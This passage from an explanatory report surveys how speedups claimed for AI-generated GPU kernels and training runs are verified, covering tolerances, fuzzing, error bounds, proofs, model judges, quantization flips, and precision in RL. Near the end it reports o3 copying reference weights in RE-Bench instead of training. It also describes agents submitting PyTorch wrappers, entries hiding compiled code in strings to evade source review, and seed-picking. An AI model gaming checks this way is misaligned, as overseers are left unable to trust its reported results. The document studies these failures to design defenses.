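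*SOL-ExecBench* automates the calculation with SOLAR, a tool that traces the PyTorch reference, counts its operations and the bytes it must move, and divides by the GPU's peak rates. For a matrix multiplication and an addition taken from the language model Jamba, the limit on a B200 GPU is 0.06 ms. The benchmark's developers review any kernel that runs faster than its limit. Such a kernel may be legitimate, because SOLAR uses only the shapes of the tensors. Multiplying two triangular matrices takes about a sixth as many multiplications as a full product, so a correct kernel could in principle run six times faster than a limit based on shapes.

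The rates also have to be peak rates. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that updating a language model's weights would take 59 ms, based on the memory speed they thought achievable, but the measured time was 56 ms.

Other cheap tests examine the output. Agarwal and colleagues put every claimed speedup through four of them:

1. The error must be small relative to the output. The root sum of squares of the errors must be below 2% of the same quantity for the reference, and the largest error must be below 5% of the largest reference value.
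2. The share of the output that the kernel fills in must match the share that is nonzero in the reference.
3. The output must have any property that the operation guarantees, such as softmax rows that sum to 1.
4. The kernel must still be faster when timed again in a separate process.

An all-zero output has a relative error of 100% however small the correct values are, so it always fails the first test. The kernel that applied softmax to separate pieces of each row would have passed the second test, because it filled in its whole output. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that any one of the first three tests catches both of their wrong softmax kernels.

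*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) describes three more wrong softmax kernels that KernelBench accepts even at its newer fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴. One lacks a point where threads wait for each other, one skips half of the output, and one stores every value one place too far to the right. The shifted kernel shows why a tester needs more than one of these tests. It writes nearly all of the output and its rows sum to almost exactly 1, but its relative error on random inputs between 0 and 1 would be about 39%.

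The relative error also misses some mistakes. If a kernel leaves 0.04% of equally large entries at zero, the overall error is 2%, and only the limit on the largest error catches the missing entries. An entry less than a twentieth the size of the largest one can be completely wrong and still pass both limits. Rounding to bf16 also passes both, since its error is at most 0.4%. That was fine for Agarwal and colleagues, whose tasks all ran in bf16, but on an fp32 task the same thresholds would allow a downcast to bf16.

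These tests take little compute but are easy to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues at first gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, which made three correct convolution kernels appear to be off by 140%. Their own timing loop let the GPU's clock slow down between runs, which led them to withdraw their claim of a real speedup. They found four of their ten measurement mistakes by running a kernel they knew to be good through the whole process.

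### More revealing inputs

Changing the inputs can expose faults that no tolerance would catch on the standard ones. *KernelBench-Verified* tests each kernel on the benchmark's usual random numbers and on three rescaled copies:

| Input | Faults it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1 | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors in long sums |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Division by a tiny variance, and logarithms of numbers near zero |
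| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

A kernel must pass on all four inputs, and the timing uses only the first. The researchers dropped 2 of the 1,000 combinations of task and input because the reference itself returned NaN or infinity.

Du and colleagues measured the effect on 8,215 planted faults, each with a known input that exposes it. The four inputs raised the share of faults detected by 4.0 percentage points, and tightening the fp32 tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ added another 4.5. Rescaling cannot reveal a fault that appears only at certain sizes, such as a mishandled last block, because *KernelBench-Verified* never changes the input shapes.

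*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (published in June 2026) tests the shapes by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The tester lists each operation's dimensions and their possible sizes, deliberately including awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. For a matrix multiplication, the fuzzer picks sizes M, K and N and builds an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix. It compares the kernel's fp32 and fp16 outputs with a reference computed in fp64 on a CPU, using a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and format.

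With 30 random cases per kernel and format, the fuzzer caught all 9 faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. A later run with two more kernels gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU. A companion study found that without the awkward sizes, the fuzzer caught none of the faults that depend on shape. The paper's author wrote the mistakes in all the faulty kernels, so the perfect score does not show how often a fuzzer would catch the mistakes of a real language model.

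The random-testing recipe that Du and colleagues rebuilt was a fuzzer of this kind. It caught 86.2% of the faults in their pool but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Those rejections may be due as much to the reconstruction as to the original recipe. Du and colleagues describe making such an error in reconstruction with *KernelBench-Verified*. They first guessed much larger inputs than it uses, saw correct kernels fail, and then found that their guess was the cause.

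Their remedy is to run a known correct kernel on every proposed input and discard any input on which it fails. From the rest, they chose inputs to cover as many faults as possible. The method first picks the input that exposes the most faults, then the one that exposes the most remaining faults, and so on. If input A exposes faults 1 to 4, B exposes faults 4 and 5, and C exposes faults 1 and 2, the method picks A, then B, and leaves out C.

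To check that the chosen inputs were not tailored to particular faults, Du and colleagues also chose them using half of the faults and scored them on the other half:

| Inputs per task | All faults | Held-out faults |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's five random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

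Two chosen inputs therefore detect far more than five random ones. The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. For example, a kernel that finds the position of the largest value in each column may misread only the last row, and an input with a spike in that row exposes the error. The ordinary input is necessary because 90 faults appeared only with dense random numbers. In an input that is mostly zeros, a wrong index often reads another zero.

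The held-out faults come from the same rules and the same simple kernels as the others, so 94.8% is probably too high for other kinds of fault. The method also takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to write a correct kernel for each task, plant faults in it and find inputs that expose them.

A language model can do part of that work. Du and colleagues asked one to write inputs for 1,154 faults that KernelBench's own inputs miss. When the prompt only warned that tests can overlook subtle bugs, the model's inputs caught 42.9% of the faults, compared with 21.6% for random fuzzing. When the prompt described the common types of fault and how large the numbers could safely be, the inputs caught 61.0%, though the model also had more attempts. Showing the model the altered lines of code gave a lower rate, 57.3%, apparently because it concentrated on the examples it saw.

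### Tolerances measured from correct kernels

Another repair keeps a tolerance but sets it from measured errors. Sarkar runs a correct kernel many times for each combination of operation and format and records the largest error in each run. The new absolute tolerance is 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For attention in fp16, the largest error was below about 0.000015 in 95% of runs, so a tolerance of 0.000023 replaced the hand-picked 0.05.

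The gain in detection came mostly from faults that appear only at certain shapes. For one faulty softmax kernel, the share of fp16 runs that failed rose from 28% to 66%, while the fp32 share stayed at 61%. For a GELU kernel that was wrong by a constant factor, the old tolerance already caught 96% of runs, and the new one caught no more.

Sarkar set the tolerances and counted false alarms on the same runs, and left a test on separate runs to future work. Shi ran such a test on kernels from three libraries. Tolerances set by Sarkar's rule rejected 32% of later correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM, far more than the 1.1% Sarkar found. On rows whose mean square or variance was close to ε, they rejected 90% to 100%.

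The errors were measured on particular inputs, so a new kind of input can produce larger errors. Shi compared the kernels with low-precision PyTorch, while Sarkar used an fp64 reference, which explains part of the gap. But variants of the rule, including some with an fp64 reference, still rejected 23% to 54%.

*SOL-ExecBench* also measures its tolerances, by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs require. Each test also sets the share of elements that must match. The paper lists undeclared downcasts as an exploit, but its rules allow a kernel to compute in lower precision if the input and output formats are unchanged and the result meets the tolerance. The tolerance therefore still determines which downcasts count as speedups, but it now reflects the accuracy of the reference.

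### Error bounds derived from the program

A tester can also calculate the allowable error from the computation. The simplest version is a formula based on the formats and the length of the sum. The proposal for AMD's aiter library sets the relative tolerance to the largest of three numbers: the unit roundoff of the arithmetic, the unit roundoff of the output, and the unit roundoff of the running total multiplied by the number of terms. For 4,096 terms with an fp32 total and a bf16 output, the largest is 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%. With a bf16 total it is 16, so almost any answer would pass. The tolerance is that loose because no accuracy can be guaranteed for such a sum.

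Shi's tool numoracle works out a separate bound for every output element from the actual input. The tester writes the reference program with the precision plan attached, so that each operation states the format it rounds to. The tool runs that program in float64 and keeps, for each intermediate value, the value itself and a record of the errors that a correct kernel could have made so far. The record grows by simple rules:

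- Rounding a value adds an error of up to the unit roundoff times the size of the value, including the error it already carries.
- When the program adds two values, errors from separate roundings partly cancel, so sizes a and b combine to √(a² + b²). Errors from the same rounding add up in full.
- A sum of n terms adds a typical error of √n × u × (the sum of the sizes of the terms), or n in place of √n in the worst case.
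- Multiplication scales the error in each factor by the size of the other factor.
- A function such as the exponential scales the error by its slope at that point, and adds the error of the library routine that computes it.

Normalization needs a wide tolerance on rows where the mean square is tiny, because 1/√x is very steep near zero. The slope rule widens the bound automatically on those rows and keeps it narrow elsewhere.

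At the end, the bound for each element is

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

D covers the errors that the tool does not treat as random, W is the worst-case total of the other errors, R is their typical size, N is the number of output elements, and δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm for the whole kernel call. With a million outputs and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 7.7.

A correct kernel that multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ and sums the products is off by 8 if it stores the multiplier in bf16 and adds in fp32. Rounding can change the multiplier by up to 0.0039, and all 4,096 products share that error, so it can reach 16.1 in the total. The fp32 additions contribute at most 1.0, so the bound is 17.1, which accepts the kernel's error of 8. If the tool treated the 4,096 errors as independent, its bound would be 1.42 and it would reject every correct kernel.

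The bound also adapts to cancellation. For 10,000,000 + 0.4 − 10,000,000 in fp32, the absolute values of the terms add up to 20,000,000, so the worst-case error of three additions is about 3.6. Both correct answers, 0 and 0.4, pass. An answer of 3 would pass too, because summing these numbers in fp32 in an arbitrary order guarantees nothing better. Unlike an absolute tolerance, the bound also shrinks in proportion to the numbers.

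For outputs in a small format, numoracle runs a second check. Suppose the value before the final rounding is 1.913. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.90625 and 1.9140625, and correct rounding gives the second. A kernel that cuts off the extra digits returns the first, with an error of 0.0068. A tolerance of 2⁻⁸ of the value allows errors up to 0.0075, so it would miss this mistake. The second check accepts only bf16 numbers that a correct kernel could have stored, which here means only 1.9140625.

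Shi tested the tool on 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM in three formats, on two generations of GPU. On each GPU it accepted all 3,960 runs of correct kernels and all 30,000 runs of versions with harmless changes, such as a different block size. The table compares it with fixed checks on the main test inputs, with results pooled over the three libraries.

| Check | Faults caught, of 124 | Correct runs rejected, of 3,600 |
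|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0 |
| aiter formula | 83 | 646 |
| Tolerance of 10⁻² | 76 | 208 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 59 | 1,210 |

Shi also replayed seven changes from the histories of Liger-Kernel and Unsloth. The tool flagged the old code in six cases and never flagged the repaired code. In the seventh case, the GEGLU change made to match Hugging Face, the old kernel was accurate. The tool also flagged vLLM's faulty Mamba2 kernel in all 120 runs.

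Three of the eight missed faults put the constant ε in the wrong place in a normalization. On ordinary rows this changes the output by about one part in a million, which bf16 rounding hides. The tool caught every instance on rows close to ε, so catching these faults depends on including such rows in the tests.

The kernels took 87 to 168 microseconds and the checks took 4.9 to 13.8 milliseconds, a median of 83 times as long. Running the checks at every step of a large training run would be slow, but they take little time compared with the time a language model needs to write a kernel. The reference was 2 to 29 lines of code for most operations, but 145 for Mamba2, including its supporting functions.

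The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Rounding errors average zero. This fails for structured inputs, and a stricter mode drops the assumption at the price of wider bounds, 4.4 times as wide for one loss function.
- The GPU's library functions and matrix units are as accurate as the tool expects. Shi measures them on each GPU in under a minute. The matrix units on both GPUs turned out to round totals toward zero, which already breaks the first assumption, so the tool handles them separately.
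- Nothing overflows. When the tool cannot rule out overflow, it returns "inconclusive", as it did for 634 runs on rescaled inputs on each GPU.
- The precision plan is right. During development, one plan listed a product as fp32 when the kernel computed it in bf16, and the tool raised false alarms until Shi corrected the plan.

The last assumption is also the tool's main advantage for judging a downcast, because someone has to write down which roundings the kernel may make, and the bound follows from that decision.

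### Contract tests

Some properties need no numerical tolerance. Shah and Shrestha turned the categories in *Kernel Contracts* into twelve tests. Ten of them made up the stricter checks that they ran on the 2,638 accepted kernels. These four show the range:

| Test | Needs a tolerance | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Put NaN and infinity at known places in the input. The output must have them where the reference does | No | 34.2% |
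| Change the shape of the input | Yes | 18.1% |
| Supply fp16 inputs. The kernel must still add in fp32 | Yes | 13.8% |
| Run the kernel five times. The bytes must be identical and the outputs must not share memory | No | 4.9% |

Overall, 39.5% of the kernels either failed a tolerance-free test or could not run. Without the NaN and infinity test in the first row, that figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that the test is fair because each kernel is presented as a replacement for a particular PyTorch module, and how that module handles NaN is part of its behavior. A user who never feeds NaN to the kernel could reasonably disagree, for example about the cumulative product that stops at zero.

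The test for identical bytes is stricter than a precision plan. The plan allows threads to add their results in whatever order they finish, but the sums may then differ slightly between runs and fail the test. The test also caught a fault in a kernel that ran 4.04 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was faster because it reused the same output memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

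Of these tests, the fp32 total comes closest to detecting a downcast inside a kernel. It needs a long sum, because the difference would not show in a short one. An fp16 total of ones, for example, stalls at 2,048.

Shah and Shrestha defend their tests against the charge that they are too strict. Seven kernels of their own passed every test that applied, although they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances. They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken, 8 dependent on the choice of tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the tests.

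A second collection shows that a contract has to fit the task. All 213 of its kernels failed because they supported only fp32 by design and the tests also required fp16 and bf16. With the precision tests removed, 20.2% failed, mostly because they worked only for one shape.

### Formal proofs

A proof of equivalence covers every input that the specification allows, including those no one has tested. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They prove that it is sound, meaning it never approves a pair of kernels that differ. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, meaning it can approve every equivalent pair. It has verified convolutions, matrix multiplications and several forms of attention, including kernels written by language models.

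Volta proves equivalence over the real numbers and, as Shi points out, abstracts away conversions between floating-point formats. A kernel that converts its inputs to fp16 computes the same real-valued function as one that stays in fp32, so such a proof cannot distinguish them. Nor can it detect the accuracy lost by algebraic rewrites such as one-pass variance, softmax without subtracting the maximum, and Strassen's method, which are all exact over the real numbers. Proofs are strongest on the faults that tolerances handle worst, such as swapped rows and columns, a wrong index, or a shortcut that works only for positive inputs.

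Martínez and Sorensen had language-model agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer proves the kernel correct before converting it to CUDA. The agents produced verified solutions for all 100 of KernelBench's level 1 tasks. For 14 of them, such as ReLU and the maximum, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it guarantees only that the result approximates the right formula, with no limit on the rounding error.

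In one of the paper's examples, a textbook kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which adds about a million products from left to right, differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5 and failed KernelBench's check. Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost at each addition, reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same proof, so the proof doesn't account for this rounding error. The paper says that the correct outputs are around 1, but a million products of random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about 262,000. The largest error is therefore about 0.02%, twice the relative tolerance.

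Martínez and Sorensen also found five matrix multiplication kernels that failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and passed at 10⁻³. Triton, the language they used, runs fp32 multiplications in TF32 by default. Switching that setting to full fp32 made all five pass at 10⁻⁴. They call TF32 an "equally defensible" choice, but that is true only if nobody has specified the precision. The proofs do not settle whether TF32 is acceptable, and they leave concrete error bounds to future research. Combining a proof of the formula with an error bound like numoracle's would cover both the formula and the numerical error.

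The proofs also depend on people, who must check that the specification matches what the user wants and trust the verifier, the conversion to CUDA and the GPU compiler. Early in the project, the agents submitted wrappers that only called PyTorch, so the researchers banned these in writing and reviewed each solution. The researchers say most of the verified kernels could be faster.

### Language-model judges

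A language model can read a kernel's source code and look for suspicious shortcuts. This needs no reference output, precision plan or planted faults, and it can find code that tests never trigger. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel could compute softmax correctly except when the input contains a few secret values. Random tests would almost never hit those values, but the condition is visible in the source.

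The two judges in *KernelBench-Verified* caught shortcuts that had passed all the hidden tests, but the researchers overruled them on two kernels with fixed loop lengths. These were disagreements about what the task allows, so a better model would not necessarily settle them. The judge's instructions need to specify whether a kernel may depend on the tested shapes, ignore NaN or use a smaller format.

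Shah and Shrestha make a related objection. A fixed test gives the same result under the same conditions, and others can measure its error rate, while a model judge's error rate depends on the model and on the kernel it is judging. A tester would have to measure how often the judge approves bad kernels before relying on it.

*SOL-ExecBench* adds a model judge to its other checks. The judge reads every submission before it runs and looks for patterns that are hard to detect automatically, such as stored answers or work hidden outside the timed section. A person then reviews any kernel that could become a new baseline. Some submissions got around the source review by including compiled machine code as a long string and loading it at run time.

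## Speedups judged by final loss or accuracy

Some benchmarks set a target for the whole program, such as a certain accuracy for a trained model, and time how long the program takes to reach it. Entrants may use any arithmetic as long as the program meets the target, so nobody has to decide whether a downcast counts as a speedup. But a program can meet the target and still be worse in ways the target does not measure.

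### MLPerf's quality targets

The training tests in MLPerf, a benchmark suite for AI hardware, measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality target. In the first round, the image-recognition model had to classify 74.9% of test images correctly.

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so it includes any extra steps needed because of lost precision. Suppose switching to FP8 halves the time per step. If the model then needs 30% more steps, training takes 0.5 × 1.3 = 65% as long, which is a real speedup. If it needs twice as many steps, training takes just as long as before, although the system processes twice as many examples per second.

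MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, says in *Benchmark Suite Results* that the closed division requires the same model as the reference implementation, while the open division allows a different one. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction*, which describes round v3.0, says closed entries must also use the reference's data preparation, training method, settings and quality target. The rules approve ten number formats in advance, from fp64 down to 4-bit integers. The closed division therefore fixes almost everything except the arithmetic, whereas the TOP500 rules fix the arithmetic too.

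AMD used this freedom in its 2026 submission, moving its lowest-precision calculations from FP8 to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, on both of its language-model tests.

Training times vary between runs. MLCommons estimates that, even after averaging several runs, results are accurate only to about ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the others. It also corrects for runs that finish in fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than the reference would need with the same settings. If a 40-minute run takes 8 epochs instead of the expected 10, it counts as 50 minutes. This removes the benefit of a lucky run, and also of any change that made the model learn in fewer epochs.

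### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model starts from a GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text held out from training. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8%.

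The early 2025 rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, forbid changes to the training and validation text. Entrants may change the model's structure, the training method and the number formats, but they must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a custom FP8 version of the model's last layer among the improvements.

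METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents share the credit for four of them, including one that fused the steps of the loss calculation into a single kernel.

One of the agents also found a bug that people had missed for months. The compiled code ignored a setting called `window_size`, so the program did not run as written. A loss target cannot expose such a bug if the model still reaches 3.28.

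The target also applies to only one small model. METR warns that techniques that help a model of this size may not help one with 100 billion parameters. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* makes the same criticism and adds that the contest suffers from benchmark hacking. But Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2.

### How luck can beat a loss target

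Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different losses. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes a record that added a small learned correction to the attention step, which allowed training to stop 30 steps earlier. The table shows ten runs of each version on H200 GPUs. The last column gives the probability, from a one-sided t-test on these figures, of a mean loss this low or lower if the true mean were 3.28.

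| Version | Steps | Time | Mean loss | Standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 | 0.12 |
| Previous record, stopped early | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 | above 0.99 |
| New method | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 | 0.0014 |

The new method's mean is 0.00135 below the target. The standard error is 0.00105 / √10 = 0.00033, so the mean is about four standard errors below the target, which gives p = 0.0014. The previous record is so close to the target that ten runs on this machine would not have been enough to qualify it.

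djdumpling also gives 0.0014 as the significance of the improvement in loss over the previous record. That comparison gives a p of about 0.1, so the evidence that the new method meets the target is much stronger than the evidence that it has a lower loss than the old one.

Now suppose that an entrant simply stops the previous record 10 steps early. Stopping 30 steps early raised the loss by 0.00375, so 10 steps should raise it to about 3.2807 and save about half a second. This version misses the target on average. The table shows how often it would pass anyway if its losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.00145:

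| Requirement | Chance of passing once | Chance of at least one pass in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One run at or below 3.28 | 31% | 98% |
| Mean of 10 runs at or below 3.28 | 6% | 48% |
| Mean of 10 runs below 3.28 with p < 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The significance test makes a lucky pass rare for any single method, but not for an entrant who tries many. A method with a true mean of exactly 3.28 passes 1% of the time, so someone who tries 100 such methods has a 63% chance that at least one passes. Running the method that passed ten more times, and testing only the new runs, would expose most lucky passes, because such a method would again have only a 1% chance of passing.

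This matters more when AI agents do the searching, because they can try hundreds of variants. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked on their own to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss. Results had to pass a statistical check meant to stop entrants from picking lucky random seeds. The best validated result, from Claude Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, compared with 3,290 for the starting point and 2,600 for the best human entry.

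Another defense is to require a minimum improvement. According to *Record submissions*, OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest requires a new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005 and show p < 0.01. That minimum is more than three times the standard deviation in djdumpling's runs, so noise of that size would rarely produce a record.

### The LLM Foundry task

The "Optimize LLM Foundry" task in RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI agents, constrains the resulting model much more tightly than a loss target does. The agent has to make a script that fine-tunes a language model on four H100 GPUs run faster, without changing what the script does apart from small floating-point errors. The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds. A solution is valid only if the absolute differences between the weights of the new model and those of the reference model add up to less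 than 5.3.

This leaves little room for lower precision. If the model had 100 million weights, the average difference per weight could be at most 0.00000005. Rounding fp32 weights of around 0.02 to bf16 would change each one by about 0.00003 on average, for a total difference of about 3,000.

But an agent can meet the condition without any training by copying the reference model's weights, which gives a difference of zero and a very short running time.

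*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent test of OpenAI's o3. A language model read the records of all ten runs and judged that o3 had evaded the task in every one, without really trying to speed up the training. In one run, o3 wrote that "real training is unnecessary for scoring". METR had earlier reported evasion rates of almost 100% on this task.

The test's author then tried four changes to the instructions:

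- A sentence forbidding the agent to copy the reference model made no difference.
- A longer, clearer prompt with the same ban made no difference either.
- A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification produced genuine attempts in 7 of 10 runs. In these, o3 tried ordinary speedups, such as turning off activation checkpointing, which saves memory by computing some values twice.
- A casual request, written as if from a colleague, brought the evasion back.

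If the warning had no effect, a gap of 0 in 10 versus 7 in 10 would arise by chance about once in 650 comparisons, so the warning probably did have an effect. The exact rates are less certain, because the author checked the judge on only a few examples and ran a port of the task rather than the original. The explicit ban failed, which suggests that o3 was not simply misunderstanding the task.

A tester could catch a script that returns a copy of the reference model by running the script on new training data. The right weights would then be different, so the copy would fail.

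### Equal accuracy, different answers

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, in a format with fewer bits. Developers usually justify it by showing that the smaller model has about the same accuracy on standard tests.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that quantization flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven tests, six quantization methods changed the accuracy of 16-bit models by at most 2%, but five of them flipped many answers, up to 13.6%.

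The gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. Otherwise, a random change would spoil a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gave its first choice a probability 0.758 higher than its second when it was right, but only 0.434 higher when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

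Suppose the original model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. The quantized model changes about 33 of those answers, all to wrong ones, and about 46 of the 350 wrong answers. If half of those 46, or 23, become right, accuracy falls from 65% to 64%, but 56 answers have switched between right and wrong, and another 23 have changed from one wrong option to another.

An average loss can hide changes in the same way. Suppose the original model assigns log-probabilities of −2 and −4 to two correct tokens, and the quantized model assigns −3 to both. Both models have an average loss of 3. Dutta and colleagues recommend also reporting the KL divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's probabilities have moved from the original's at each token, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel out.

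They concede that accuracy may be enough if users give the model tasks very similar to the test. For other tasks, the flips matter, and models with many flips did noticeably worse on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, 8-bit and 4-bit versions from one quantization library flipped 12% to 30% of the answers.

Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Storing the weights in 4 bits barely changed accuracy and flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers. But it could still move the scores behind a model's answers toward those it gives when an average image replaces the real one, so the model may be relying less on the picture.

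*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) separates three effects that an accuracy score combines: how far quantization moves the model's probabilities, how often this changes the chosen token, and how often a changed token leads to a different final answer. The last effect depends on the task, because a changed token early in a long calculation can alter everything after it.

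Restarting a model or changing its batch size can flip answers even without quantization, because the order of the additions changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a method from Blagojevich and Sunderland that subtracts this background rate. If restarts alone flip 2% of answers and the quantized model flips 5%, quantization accounts for about 3 percentage points.

### Degraded Claude responses in 2025

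Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, one corrupted the choice of tokens, and the third involved mixed-precision arithmetic and an approximate algorithm.

When Claude writes text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. To avoid very unlikely tokens, the program keeps only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99. This requires a top-k operation, which finds the k highest values. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used an approximate top-k because it was much faster. It was supposed to be able to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would rarely matter.

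The probabilities were in bf16, but the TPU's vector units work in fp32, and the compiler converted some operations to fp32 to save time. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely. Suppose the highest probability is 0.4010 in fp32, which rounds to 0.4004 in bf16. If one step finds the maximum in fp32 and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, the second step drops the best token. Raising the precision of only part of a program can therefore cause an error.

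In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an occasional missing token. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper compiler bug that sometimes made the approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. According to the technology news site InfoQ (2025), the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

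Anthropic's regular evaluations did not reveal the problems that users reported. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong final answer. The top-k fault also depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen errors, and the overlapping bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware.

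Such a fault is hard to detect from an accuracy score. Suppose it affects 1% of requests and lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.2 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 160,000 questions. Comparing approximate and exact top-k directly on the same probabilities could reveal the fault with far fewer examples, as long as the comparison included the batch sizes that triggered it.

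Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one and moved more operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of speed. The slowdown from using exact top-k was smaller than it had once been. The company also said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

The choice of tests also matters when there is no numerical fault. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction four days after its release.

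### Bf16 and fp16 in reinforcement learning

Two number formats can also give the same accuracy on a finished model but very different results when developers train it further. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning usually uses a fast inference program to generate answers with the current model. A separate training program then computes the probability of each answer and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. The method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities, but their kernels round differently.

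The differences can build up over a long answer. If one program gives each token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, its probability for a 5,000-token answer is higher by a factor of about e⁵, or 148. If the direction of the difference varies randomly from token to token, the two probabilities for the whole answer typically differ by only about 7%.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared bf16 with fp16, which has eight times finer precision. They first tested an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters on two sets of competition math problems, with 32 attempts per problem:

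| Format | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| fp16 | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| fp32 | 62.4% | 28.4% |

The three formats are interchangeable by this measure, but the mismatch between the inference and training programs, measured over whole answers, was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16.

To test the effect on training, the researchers chose 1,460 math problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Every problem was within its reach, so a sound training method should approach 100% accuracy on them. They tried several methods, including some that correct for the mismatch by giving each token or answer a weight based on the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. They also repeated the experiment in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

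| Training method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common method | bf16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each token | bf16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each answer | bf16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic method with a correction for each answer | fp16 | 99% | Stable |

After training, the best bf16 run on the small model also scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for fp16. Fp16 also trained faster or more stably on a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and a model from another family, where bf16 training became unstable after about 150 steps.

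Another experiment supports the explanation that rounding caused the collapse. When the researchers kept bf16 for training but ran inference in fp32, training became stable. But fp32 inference was almost three times slower, while using fp16 for both training and inference caused no slowdown.

Fp16's narrow range can turn small gradients into zeros. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number afterward. Qi and colleagues do not claim that fp16 is always the better format, and they expect that very large models might exceed its range. Bf16 remains the usual choice for pretraining, the first stage of training, because its wider range makes training more stable.

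## What agents learn from a speed reward behind a tolerance

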